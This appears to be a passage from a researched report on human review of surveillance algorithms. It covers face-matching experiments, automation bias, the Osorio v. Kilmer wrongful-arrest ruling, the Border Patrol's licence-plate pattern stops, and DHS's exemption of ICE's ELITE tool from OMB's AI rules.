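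Aging caused part of the difficulty, since the older photographs of adults were almost ten years old on average. But people did just as badly when the applicant was not in the list, and aging can't explain that. White and colleagues attribute this to the size of the database. Software that searches a million faces finds very convincing lookalikes, so a more powerful search makes the reviewer's job harder. A long police watchlist probably has the same effect, because the strangers it falsely matches really do resemble somebody on it.

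True matches were more common in the test than they are in real work. Perhaps 1 passport application in 400 is fraudulent, and White and colleagues expect staff to miss even more matches when they see so few.

An officer beside a facial recognition van has the simpler task of comparing one photograph with the person in front of them. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports an earlier experiment closer to this task, in which passport officers checked photo ID against the person presenting it. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else.

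### How a machine's verdict shifts the reviewer's judgment

An alert shows staff that the software has judged two faces to be the same, whereas the passport lists did not indicate which candidate was right, or whether any of them was.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin measured how such a verdict affected 376 volunteers in Maryland. Each volunteer looked at 12 difficult pairs of faces, with no time limit, and rated how certain they were that each pair showed one person or two. Some saw only the faces, while others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", that they believed came from a computer or another human. The researchers had assigned the labels so that each pair carried the wrong one for half of the volunteers who saw labels.

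| Label | Same-person pairs judged the same | Different-person pairs judged the same | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two kinds of pair apart from how readily they answer "same". If H is the share of same-person pairs that people judge the same, F is the share of different-person pairs that they judge the same, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, then

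d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Without a label, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.19) is −0.88, so d′ is about 1.4. The labels made no clear difference to d′, so volunteers could still tell the faces apart about as well as before. But the labels did shift the criterion, and after reading "same person", volunteers needed less resemblance to agree. It made no difference whether they thought the label came from a human or a computer, although more of them had said beforehand that they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face than a computer's.

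Reviewers of live alerts always work with the "same person" label. In the imaginary crowd of a million people, the software raised about 100 false alerts. Reviewers like these volunteers would let 25 of them through with the label and 19 without it, so the label would account for six wrongful stops. This effect is fairly modest, and smaller than that of the volunteers' ordinary mistakes. They would also have rejected 28% of the correct alerts.

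The effect could easily be stronger in practice. The Met's alerts are right more than 99% of the time, compared with only half the time for the labels in the experiment, so officers have much more reason to go along with them.

Howard and colleagues were following up *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), which labelled pairs of faces using an invented algorithm. The labels were right on 60% of pairs, wrong on 20% and undecided on the rest. People followed the wrong labels even after instructions to ignore them. Fysh and Bindemann suspected that labels draw attention away from the faces. The steady d′ (the ability to tell matching faces from different ones) in Howard's experiment counts against that explanation. Training officers to concentrate harder therefore won't correct a shift in their criterion, which is how readily they call two faces a match.

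Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that face recognition software influenced people's decisions more when the faces were masked and so harder to compare. In 2025, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people also relied more on automation when they were rushed. Police at a live deployment often face both conditions, because they have to compare a partly covered face with a photograph before the person walks away.

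*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, a 2024 study, found that the software helped people notice impostors, whom they tend to overlook when impostors are rare, although it could also bias them. This helps at a passport desk, where the software can warn that a face and a document do not match. A live alert never carries that warning, so the officers who receive one are likely to be biased by the software without getting its help in spotting a mismatch.

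### Discrimination that no single case reveals

A reviewer can find out whether a match is false, but discrimination is harder to catch. The largest experiment on it comes from hiring and lending, and was published in 2025 by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made decisions using AI recommendations. Some worked with a system programmed to be fair, and others with one that discriminated.

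The professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not remove the discrimination. Their choices were less biased by gender when they had the fair system, but their own prejudices still affected those choices. In interviews afterwards, participants prioritized their company's interests over fairness.

These results don't transfer to every kind of surveillance. Someone choosing between two job applicants can't check a fact that would prove the recommendation wrong, whereas an officer who doubts a face match can ask for a passport. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often police would spot a mistaken identity.

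Group fairness is much more relevant to which places and people the software selects. Each box on PredPol's map looked reasonable by itself, and an officer reading one day's map could not have seen that the software kept choosing poorer neighborhoods. Similarly, if a gun detector raised more false alerts about dark-skinned students, someone reviewing a single alert would not see the pattern. Because group fairness is a property of many decisions, even conscientious reviewers of single alerts cannot check it, and the task falls to what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight.

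The interview findings probably apply here too. Police forces have no profits to protect, but they want arrests, and private security staff can feel the same pressure.

### Ben Green's objection to requiring a human

Evidence like this led Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, to argue that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. His 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examined 41 policies, many of which let a government use a risky algorithm if a person supervises it. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so it offers little protection. He also argues that requiring it makes a flawed tool look acceptable and gives the agency and the supplier somebody to blame. He would require agencies to show in advance that the algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight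 works. The public would then decide whether to allow it.

The EDPS is less hostile to human oversight but lists several mistaken assumptions behind it. One is that a decision is not automated if a human makes the final choice. From 2017 the police in Durham, in northeast England, used a program called HART to rate how likely suspects were to reoffend. Officers had the final say over who went into a rehabilitation program, but they often followed HART's recommendations. Where operators rely this heavily on a system, the EDPS recommends treating it as fully automatic and applying the corresponding safeguards.

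A system will hand unusual cases over to a person only if somebody has built in a way for it to detect cases it can't handle reliably. Flock's plate reader had no such mechanism, so when it read a New Jersey manufacturer's plate, the Plymouth police received an ordinary alert.

The EDPS also doubts that combining people and machines gives the strengths of both. A slow human can delay a fast system without making it more accurate, and a person who does not understand the system may defer to it or distrust it at the wrong moment.

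Despite their errors, Howard's volunteers rejected three-quarters of the false matches that came with a "same person" label, and without a reviewer nobody would have rejected any. This is a good argument for human review if the alternative is running the same software unsupervised, but a poor one if the alternative is not buying the software. Green argues that the promise of a human reviewer makes agencies more likely to buy it. Much then depends on whether review is inherently bad or agencies just do it badly.

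### How much training, time and displays help

Gaube and colleagues take the second view. They accept that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility but not the means to prevent harm. But they think oversight can work if agencies choose and train the right people and give them the time, authority and information they need. The experiments support some of these claims much better than others.

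The gap of 21 percentage points between the facial examiners and the ordinary passport staff is the best evidence that training helps. The examiners were better at not picking the wrong person, which is the skill needed to reject a false alert, but they missed true matches about as often as everyone else. However, there were only seven of them, and White and colleagues could not tell whether training had made the examiners good or whether people with a talent for faces had stayed in the job. White and colleagues suggest testing staff and giving the work to those who score well. This might achieve more than a training course, because individual scores varied so widely.

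Expertise does not remove automation bias, either. In the radiology experiment that the EDPS cites, wrong suggestions misled radiologists at every level of experience.

A second reviewer helps somewhat. Howard and colleagues report that earlier research found pairs of people match faces better than individuals do, but only about as well as the better member of the pair would alone. They also describe a stronger arrangement, in which an examiner decides without seeing the algorithm's answer and a third party combines the two decisions. This suits a detective who has weeks to decide, but it is hard to arrange for a live alert because the alert reveals the algorithm's answer.

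More time helps reviewers mainly because rushing makes them worse at catching mistakes. Howard's volunteers had no time limit, but the labels still influenced their judgments.

Better displays have the least evidence to support them. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted to know what the system was bad at so they could look there first. The participants then designed displays on paper, but nobody tested whether these would help people catch more errors.

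The EDPS recommends showing operators a confidence score. This could backfire if the software gives false matches high scores, and there is some evidence of that from a casino in Reno, Nevada, where police arrested Jason Killinger after a false match. In a sworn statement reported in Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, a former guard at the casino said he received up to a dozen false alerts a day with similarity scores of 100%, some of them about people who looked nothing like the person on file. He estimated that about half of all alerts were false, while the casino's security director put the figure at around 10%.

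Killinger was carrying a valid driver's license in his own name. The arresting officer suggested that somebody at the state's motor vehicle department might have conspired to give him a false identity. A prosecutor who could not confirm the identification passed the case to a detective, Monique Sheahan. She watched body camera footage of the man the casino had banned and saw that he was not Killinger. According to court records, her superiors then ordered her not to write up her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful. Laboratory experiments can't measure this kind of obstacle, because participants are free to record their answers.

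Sheahan succeeded partly because she used evidence that the software had not. A reviewer who looks at the same two photographs as the software may well make the same mistake, because, as Howard and colleagues point out, similar features may mislead both people and algorithms. None of the face-matching experiments allowed participants to look up a record or make a phone call, so the results probably underestimate how well an investigator who makes such checks could catch mistakes.

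### Osorio v. Kilmer: an arrest on a face match

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky considered whether a detective who had apparently not tried to catch a system's mistakes could be sued for that failure. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an article on the Spanish-language legal news site Diario Judicial, describes the case in detail.

On August 30, 2024, a man tried to cash a suspicious check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller thought his Texas driver's license looked fake and turned him away. Ryan Kilmer, a detective with the Florence police, later ran a still from the bank's cameras through facial recognition software. It returned a mugshot and a photograph from a Facebook profile under a different name. Kilmer concluded, for reasons not in the record, that the profile belonged to the man in the mugshot, Alain Vizcay Osorio.

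Judging by the images in the court file, Osorio and the man at the bank were both Black and had facial hair, but differed in head shape, haircut, features and complexion. Kilmer nevertheless swore in a criminal complaint that he had found the mugshot "using investigative tools", without mentioning facial recognition, and that he had compared it with the video and concluded that the men matched.

A court issued a warrant based on this complaint. Police arrested Osorio in Florida on January 9, 2025, and the authorities extradited him to Kentucky, where he was released on bail on January 24. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the check. Several people had reviewed the accusation by then, but the court that issued the warrant had no reason to ask how reliable the software match was,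 because it did not know that the accusation rested on one.

Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer asked the judge, S. Chad Meredith, to rule for him on the written claims alone. He also invoked qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. He argued that no earlier case had found it unconstitutional to rely only on facial recognition.

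Meredith refused, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report.

A valid warrant normally defeats a claim of false arrest. But it does not if the officer obtained the warrant by making misleading statements, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and the rest of the complaint would not have justified an arrest. Meredith found that Osorio had described such a case. Apart from the "investigative tools" and the supposed match, nothing in the complaint connected Osorio with the bank.

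On immunity, the judge relied on earlier rulings that officers may not base an arrest on unreliable evidence or on recklessly false statements. He added that the violation would have been obvious even without those rulings. He imagined a detective walking down the street, asking a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, about each passer-by, and then requesting a warrant based on "investigative tools". Facial recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, he wrote, but trusting it without question is not very different in principle.

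Kilmer's department had a policy that treated facial recognition as a lead and required further investigation before an arrest. In Meredith's view, the policy put the detective on notice that he could not rely on the match alone. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had no written policy when a detective there sought a warrant for Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail after a false match. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the detective and the city also claim immunity and deny relying on the match alone. If the lack of a policy helped their defense, other departments would have a reason not to write one.

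The Kentucky ruling is narrower than some of its language suggests. Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true, so he did not find that Kilmer had broken the law or owed damages. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and could still get immunity if the evidence differs from the allegations. The ruling does not stop police from using facial recognition to find suspects, and other courts do not have to follow it. It also leaves open how much corroboration is enough. Kilmer swore that he had compared the two faces himself, but Meredith could give that little weight because the men looked so different. Meredith did not have to decide whether an officer's own comparison would justify an arrest when the software has found a convincing lookalike.

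## The US Border Patrol's search for suspicious journeys

The US Border Patrol looks for drivers whose journeys seem suspicious and asks local police to pull them over for some other reason. Joel Babb, a sheriff's deputy in Bexar County, Texas, testified that when he stops a driver because of another agency's tip, he typically writes that the stop was "subsequent to prior knowledge." Some of these tips come from the Border Patrol. In Kentucky, a court did not learn that software had picked out Alain Vizcay Osorio because a similar phrase, "investigative tools," was used instead.

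In the Associated Press (AP) investigation *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, Tau and Burke (2025) first described how the program works on American roads. They interviewed eight former officials with direct knowledge of it and reviewed thousands of pages of court and government documents.

### How a journey becomes suspicious

Roadside cameras photograph passing vehicles, and software reads each plate and stores it with the location. The Border Patrol's parent agency, CBP, calls the system the Conveyance Monitoring and Predictive Recognition System, or CMPRS. In a budget request for 2024, CBP said the system compares plates with "hot lists," or watchlists, to help identify travel patterns that suggest illegal activity at the border.

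Former officials say the agency also learned to use stored plate data to work out what it calls "patterns of life" for vehicles, and that an algorithm can flag an unusual pattern for a person to inspect. CMPRS can select a driver whom nobody suspected, unlike the software that picked out Feder in Plymouth and Thompson in London, which searched for a plate and a face that somebody had already put on a list.

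Many of the cameras are hidden in the drums and barrels that mark roadworks. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security said CBP might use covert plate readers for a set period and would remove them once an investigation ended. In October 2025 an AP photographer visited the sites named in more than two dozen permit applications in Arizona and found most of the hidden equipment still in place. The network also extends far inland. It has included at least four cameras around Phoenix over the years, one of them more than 120 miles from Mexico. The Border Patrol can also use plate readers owned by the Drug Enforcement Administration and by local police forces that bought them with federal grants, and for a time it had access to at least 1,600 of Flock's plate readers.

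The Border Patrol sets its own criteria for suspicion, which have included short trips to the border region, driving on backcountry roads, using a rental car and appearing to avoid checkpoints. Tau and Burke could not determine how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route, and the number of drivers affected is unknown.

Court papers from California suggest that agents can treat many kinds of journey as suspicious. In 2024 an agent stopped a Nissan Altima partly because its driver had taken six hours to cover about 50 miles from the border to Oceanside, according to The Independent's *Privacy activists call on California to remove covert license plate readers*. The agent wrote that smugglers commonly delay in this way. In a 2023 case, agents cited a "circuitous route" between Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to Jacobs's *Hidden license plate readers in California are feeding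 a federal surveillance system*. The authorities accused both drivers of links to smuggling and sought charges or seizures, so these flags may well have been right. But if quick, slow and indirect trips can all look suspicious, a great deal depends on the individual agent's judgment.

Gaps in the camera network can also count against a driver. In September 2025 an officer stopped Grace Knowles on a road trip from New Orleans towards Florida and told her that her plate showed suspicious travel patterns. He thought she was lying about having been in New Orleans because his system had no record of her car there, until a pamphlet from a whiskey museum convinced him she was telling the truth. Stanley (2026) describes the stop in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns "Suspicious"* and thinks the Border Patrol's program may have been behind it, although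 the officer said he was with the FBI.

### Alek Schott's business trip

On March 16, 2022, Alek Schott was driving home to Houston from a product demonstration near Carrizo Springs, in the oil fields of south Texas. Federal agents knew that he had stayed overnight at a hotel about 80 miles from the border and had met a woman there in the morning. She was a business contact. According to STL.News' *Jury Finds Bexar County Violated Driver’s Rights* (2026), intelligence staff had labeled the journey a "one-day turnaround," a pattern that officers sometimes associate with trafficking.

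Babb received the tip through a WhatsApp group called Northwest Highway. He knew its source only as "Kiki" and believed Kiki worked at a fusion center in Laredo, an office where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. According to court records reviewed by the AP, the Border Patrol requested the stop. It is unclear whether the algorithm flagged the trip or an analyst noticed it while looking through the plate data.

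Babb pulled Schott over at 11:15 a.m. for "drifting over that fog line pretty hard" (the painted line at the edge of the road). Schott's dashboard camera showed that he had stayed in his lane. According to *Texas Sheriff’s Deputy Falsifies Traffic Offense to Justify Unwarranted Truck Search*, a case summary by the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represents Schott, Babb then put him in the patrol car, asked about drugs and cash for about ten minutes, and called for a drug-sniffing dog when Schott refused to let him search the truck. Body camera footage shows the handler gesturing upward just before the dog jumped up at the truck. The deputies treated the jump as a sign of drugs.

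They searched the truck for nearly 40 minutes of the 76-minute stop and found nothing illegal. Babb told Schott that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens," and handed him the written warning for drifting.

### Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo's cash

In February 2025, Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo was driving from South Carolina to the border city of Brownsville, Texas, for a small company that carries furniture, clothing and other belongings to families in Mexico. In Kingsville, about 100 miles from the border, police officer Richard Beltran stopped him for driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. The Border Patrol had requested the stop, saying his black Dodge pickup and white trailer could contain contraband.

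Beltran used plate-reader data to question Gutierrez Lugo about his route. Gutierrez Lugo agreed to a search, and Border Patrol agents came to help. They found no contraband, but Beltran arrested him on suspicion of money laundering and organized crime because he had thousands of dollars in cash. Gutierrez Lugo's supervisor said the money came from customers, who usually paid in cash.

Prosecutors never charged Gutierrez Lugo and eventually dropped their attempt to keep the cash and the vehicle. The company's owner, Luis Barrios, estimates he spent $20,000 on lawyers to clear his driver's name and recover the trailer.

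### What the agent and the deputy can check

Two people have to agree before a flagged driver is pulled over, but neither is well placed to find out whether the flag is wrong. Similar human review has exempted some other immigration enforcement tools from federal AI risk rules.

The agent who inspects a journey can see from the plate data whether it is unusual, but not why somebody made it. Most people who drive to the border region and back the next day presumably have an ordinary reason, as Schott did. The deputy who receives the tip knows even less. Babb could not judge how reliable Kiki was or examine the analysis behind the message.

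In London, officers compare two faces before they decide whether to stop someone. In the Texas cases, officers checked the alert by stopping and searching the driver, so a false alert was bound to burden the driver. Babb heard an innocent explanation early on. He could have checked it by calling the customer near Carrizo Springs, much as a call to the manufacturer cleared up Feder's plate in Plymouth, but he called for the dog instead.

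The Kingsville search proved the tip about contraband wrong, which should have led to an override, but Beltran then treated the cash as suspicious. A search cannot clear a driver if the officer can replace one suspicion with another.

### Stops that hide their origin

Officers call these "whisper," "intel" or "wall" stops. "Wall" refers to walling off the real reason for a stop from the reason they give the driver.

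| Driver | Reason the officer gave | Reason behind the stop | How the real reason came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alek Schott | Drifting over the fog line | An overnight trip to south Texas | His lawsuit |
| Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo | Driving 5 mph over the limit | A Border Patrol tip about contraband | Police and court records |
| Grace Knowles | Staying in the left lane too long | "Suspicious travel patterns" | The officer showed her a map of her journeys |
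| Kyle Olson | A partly obstructed license plate | Financial activity and a criminal record | A government document from his case |

Olson's stop, in Montana, became public in September 2026. According to The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*, which summarizes a 404 Media investigation, the tip came from one of the Border Patrol's Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. A state police sergeant wrote in his report that a named Border Patrol analyst had identified the vehicle, so officers can record the source of a tip without much difficulty. Olson had cannabis in his car and faced charges, but a driver who leaves with a warning has no criminal case and so no obvious way to obtain such a report. Innocent people are therefore less likely to learn why police chose them.

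The records that do exist can be deleted or withheld. Babb deleted the Northwest Highway chat from his phone, and Schott's lawyers could recover only some of the messages. The AP obtained more than 70 pages of the group's chats from June and July 2025 through a public records request to another Texas county. In them, federal agents and deputies traded tips about little more than quick trips to the border region and exchanged home addresses and social media profiles of US citizens they had stopped. One participant had switched on disappearing messages. CBP's lawyers and staff told local governments in Arizona and Texas to withhold other records that the AP had requested.

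Courts may not learn about the program either. Former officials told the AP that the Border Patrol had tried to keep it out of police reports and court documents, and had even proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing where its covert readers were and how it used them. Dropping charges benefits defendants, even guilty ones. But defendants have the strongest reason to challenge how police found them, and no judge will hear that challenge once the charges are dropped.

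The secrecy also makes it harder for the agency to learn from its mistakes. Suppose deputies search 100 flagged trucks and find drugs in ten. Those ten searches lead to arrest reports, while the other 90 drivers get a warning for drifting or speeding. Anyone who later reviewed the arrest reports would see only the ten successes. If agents refined their idea of a suspicious journey from those reports, they wouldn't learn which patterns usually turn out to be innocent.

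### Two former officials, two accounts of success

A former agent who worked on pattern detection in California told the AP that 85% of the program's stops led to contraband once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official from another sector did not know of any success based on plate patterns alone.

Both could be telling the truth. The agent may have been counting stops where he had other evidence, such as a vehicle's behavior near a checkpoint, while his colleague was talking only about plate data. Agents' skill and the amount of smuggling may also differ between sectors. The Institute for Justice reports that Texas officers found contraband in fewer than half of the 379,680 searches that followed traffic stops in 2022. An 85% rate would be far better than that and Babb's "nine times out of 10" far worse, although Babb was reassuring a driver and may not have meant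 it as a statistic.

CBP says it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that their use is governed by a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework" as well as federal law and the Constitution. It also says the Border Patrol may legally operate anywhere in the United States, but it declines to give details, citing national security. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a smuggler who knew the definition of a quick turnaround could avoid being flagged by staying another night. National security is a weaker reason for withholding the selection criteria from judges, who could examine them in private.

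Officers did find drugs in Olson's case, which gives the agency some support. In WVIA's *A look at the secretive unit inside Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the interviewer raised this with 404 Media reporter Joseph Cox, who called it a fair criticism but noted that police had also stopped innocent people. CBP would not tell Cox whether it had a warrant for the financial data.

### Where Schott's lawsuit stands

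Schott first complained to the sheriff's office, which found no violation, according to Police1's *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*. Townhall's *Federal Jury Shatters Texas Sheriff’s Illegal AI Spying Scheme* (2026) reports that the office told him to sue if he was unhappy. He sued in June 2023.

To hold the county liable, he had to prove that its policy or custom, and not just one deputy's decision, had caused the violation. Testimony about Babb's unit helped his case. Its members described "proactive policing," in which they stopped suspected traffickers for traffic violations and used the stops to get access to their vehicles. In April 2026 a magistrate judge recommended letting the case go ahead, and the trial judge, Orlando Garcia, agreed.

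On September 28, 2026, a federal jury found that Bexar County had violated the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. It found that deputies had no lawful cause to stop Schott or search his truck, and that they held him too long. The jury awarded him the $76 he had requested, one dollar for each minute of the stop.

At the start of October, the county's lawyer planned to file motions against the verdict once the court entered its final judgment, and to consider an appeal. Texas Public Radio's *Houston area man wins Fourth Amendment case against Bexar sheriff* (2026) reports that Schott's lawyers planned to ask Garcia to order the sheriff's office to stop making traffic stops in this way. Schott's lawyers say the county used the practice on thousands of drivers over four years.

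Even if the verdict survives, it does not affect the Border Patrol's part of the process. Schott sued the county and its officers, not the federal agents who had watched his journey, and the jury did not decide whether plate readers or pattern analysis are lawful. The Supreme Court also allows police to use a traffic violation as a pretext for investigating something else, if they have a basis for believing the violation happened. Schott's dashcam showed that he had not committed the alleged violation. Gutierrez Lugo would find it much harder to challenge his stop if he really was driving at 50 mph, even though the Border Patrol had selected him in a similar way.

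An order forbidding deputies to invent traffic violations would have the same limit, because they could still follow a flagged truck until its driver committed a real one. Babb said in his deposition that "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for" under the Texas traffic code.

### Congress, the department and the courts since 2025

Four days after the AP's report, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrote to CBP asking for details of the plate readers and their use. *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (Tau and Burke, 2025) also quotes two other Democrats, Representative Dan Goldman and Senator Mark Warner, who questioned whether the program was constitutional. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's timeline of the program lists no legislation, court ruling or policy change in response. Its only later entry, from September 2026, reports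 that Border Patrol teams in Washington State and Texas were also reviewing drivers' financial records.

State governments have some power to interrupt the system, because many of the cameras stand on their land. In February 2026 more than two dozen groups asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to revoke the permits for covert readers and have the devices removed. The groups' researchers had found about 40 readers in San Diego and Imperial counties, more than half in construction barrels, but could not establish who owned each one. Highway officials in Arizona and Michigan say they check permit applications against state and federal rules but do not know how agencies use the readers.

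Most courts have allowed police to use plate readers because anyone can see a car on a public road. They have been stricter about GPS trackers and phone location data, which reveal a person's movements over time, and some judges may come to treat large collections of plate records the same way. On October 1, 2026, a federal judge ruled that an Oklahoma deputy had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching a month of a rental car's plate-reader history without a warrant, and excluded the evidence. The deputy had begun following the car only because it had California plates, according to Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026).

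That case did not involve the Border Patrol, but CMPRS also relies on plate histories. If higher courts adopted the Oklahoma judge's reasoning, agents might need a warrant to look through them. The program would have difficulty meeting that requirement, because a warrant requires evidence against a particular person, and the algorithm searches for people against whom agents don't yet have any.

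## Immigration enforcement tools exempted because a person reviews them

Besides the courts, the US government's own AI rules could provide a check on the surveillance software that agencies such as the Border Patrol use. An agency that can't meet the rules is supposed to switch the software off. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued the current rules on April 3, 2025, in memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The strictest rules apply only to "high-impact" AI. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has kept dozens of its tools out of that category, mostly on the grounds that they only support human decisions.

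### What M-25-21 requires

Under the memo, AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact. In law enforcement, these include forecasting crime, detecting weapons, recognizing faces and tracking private vehicles over time, so PredPol, Omnilert and the Met's cameras would be presumed high-impact if a federal agency ran them.

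For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the software before deployment
- write an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the software must review
- monitor the software's performance and any harm it causes
- train and assess the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm
- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
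- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document these practices. After that, they had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces this rule to a 2024 Biden administration memo, to which Friedler contributed. The paper finds that the Trump administration gave less priority to bias but kept most of the earlier structure.

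An agency can avoid the practices in several ways. It can run the software as a pilot of limited scale and duration. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice, but must first assess the risks in writing, then report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. The easiest option for a tool that the agency means to keep is for an official to determine that a presumed high-impact use does not meet the definition. The official must explain this in writing to the chief AI officer, who can overrule it, but the determination exempts the tool from all seven practices at once.

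Everyone with power over such a determination works for the executive branch. The memo creates no rights for the public, and *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) says it is unclear whether anyone can challenge a determination.

### ELITE in the inventory and in the user guide

ELITE, short for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement, is an app from the data analysis company Palantir. Deportation officers use it at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests immigrants inside the country. DHS has to publish a yearly inventory of its AI, which lists the tool as *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* and mostly describes how it processes documents. Addresses in warrants and criminal records are hard to extract, so commercial language models find them and put them into a standard format. Officers review the resulting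 leads, decide which are worth acting on and share those with other offices. ICE began using the tool on June 7, 2025.

ELITE's user guide describes a much more powerful product and labels it a "targeting tool." In January 2026, 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reported that the app shows officers a map of people they might deport, and the outlet later published a version of the guide in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. Selecting a person opens a dossier with a photograph, a date of birth and a score out of 100 for how likely the address is to be current. According to The New Republic's *ICE Is Using a Terrifying Palantir App to Determine Where to Raid*, officers can filter the map by criminal record and other criteria, or draw a shape on it to select everyone inside. Fortune (2026) reported that some of ELITE's data comes from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes.

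In a sworn deposition about a raid in Woodburn, Oregon, an ICE officer identified as JB described how agents use the map. JB said they would not go to a house with one pin and perhaps a 10% likelihood that the person lived there, but would go to "a more dense population."

Palantir says ICE uses ELITE to find the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final deportation orders or serious criminal charges. EFF replied that this conflicts with the Oregon testimony and with a version of the guide for special operations, which instructs officers to turn off the filters and "display all targets." Palantir (2026) wrote in a March letter that its contracts restrict how specific it can be.

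DHS's entry and the user guide could both be accurate. M-25-21 covers only the functions of a system that rely on AI, and it excludes software that only follows rules people have written. If language models read the addresses and ordinary code draws the map, DHS has described the AI correctly while leaving out most of what makes ELITE useful for planning a raid. It is less clear whether the confidence score counts as AI. DHS's entry doesn't mention it, but it would count under the memo if a model, however simple, learned from data how to calculate it.

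### The case for exempting ELITE, and its weak point

DHS argues that the AI outputs only addresses in a standard format, that officers validate this output before deciding what to do, and that enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation. It concludes that the output is not a principal basis for those decisions and that the minimum practices therefore do not apply.

This argument is reasonable for the address reader alone. Nobody becomes deportable because a language model copied an address from a warrant, and an officer can check the address against the warrant much more easily than they can compare two strangers' faces. Better addresses could also spare a family that has moved into a wanted person's old apartment. OMB accepts in a footnote that AI can play a part in a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the outcome.

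Review by officers doesn't settle whether a tool is high-impact, because M-25-21 allows that finding "whether there is or is not human oversight." The memo also refers to "a principal basis," not "the principal basis," so an output can qualify even if officers consider other evidence. The finding depends on how much a decision relies on the output. DHS's argument addresses the decision to act against a particular person, but ICE also decides where to send its officers. By JB's account, that decision depended heavily on the pins and their scores.

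Suppose ELITE shows 40 people at an apartment complex, each with a 30% chance of still living there, and one person at a house across town with a 90% chance. If the scores are accurate, officers can expect to find 12 people at the complex (40 × 0.3) and 0.9 at the house, so they go to the complex. About 28 of the 40 addresses are out of date, and whoever lives at them now may meet immigration officers because of somebody else's record. Checking the addresses against the original documents would not prevent this, because the model copied them correctly. Officers would need to know how old each record was and how often an address with a score of 30 is correct.

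Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* points out that such a score can't by itself justify a judicial warrant to enter a home, and suggests this helps explain why ELITE seems designed for operations across an area.

Testing and monitoring could show how reliable the scores are, but the exemption means ICE does not have to do either. The memo also does not require ICE to train and assess the officers whose review justifies the exemption, although experiments have found that reviewers miss many errors. ICE may do some of this anyway, but Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public information about ELITE's accuracy, its safeguards for human review or how agents learn to use it. 404 Media reports that Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, has sued for records that include Palantir's contracts and training material for ImmigrationOS, a related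 Palantir platform.

Reporting raises doubts about the reviewers' vetting and training. ICE added more than 12,000 employees in a rapid hiring drive. Five ICE officials told Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, that ELITE comes standard on every deportation officer's phone and that officers without completed background checks were still working in their regions. One officer who joined in the drive said ELITE was among the first apps new officers received. Some new officers also missed training because a different AI tool, meant to identify applicants with police experience, put most applicants in that group. They took four weeks of online training instead of eight, according to an NBC report that The New Republic summarizes.

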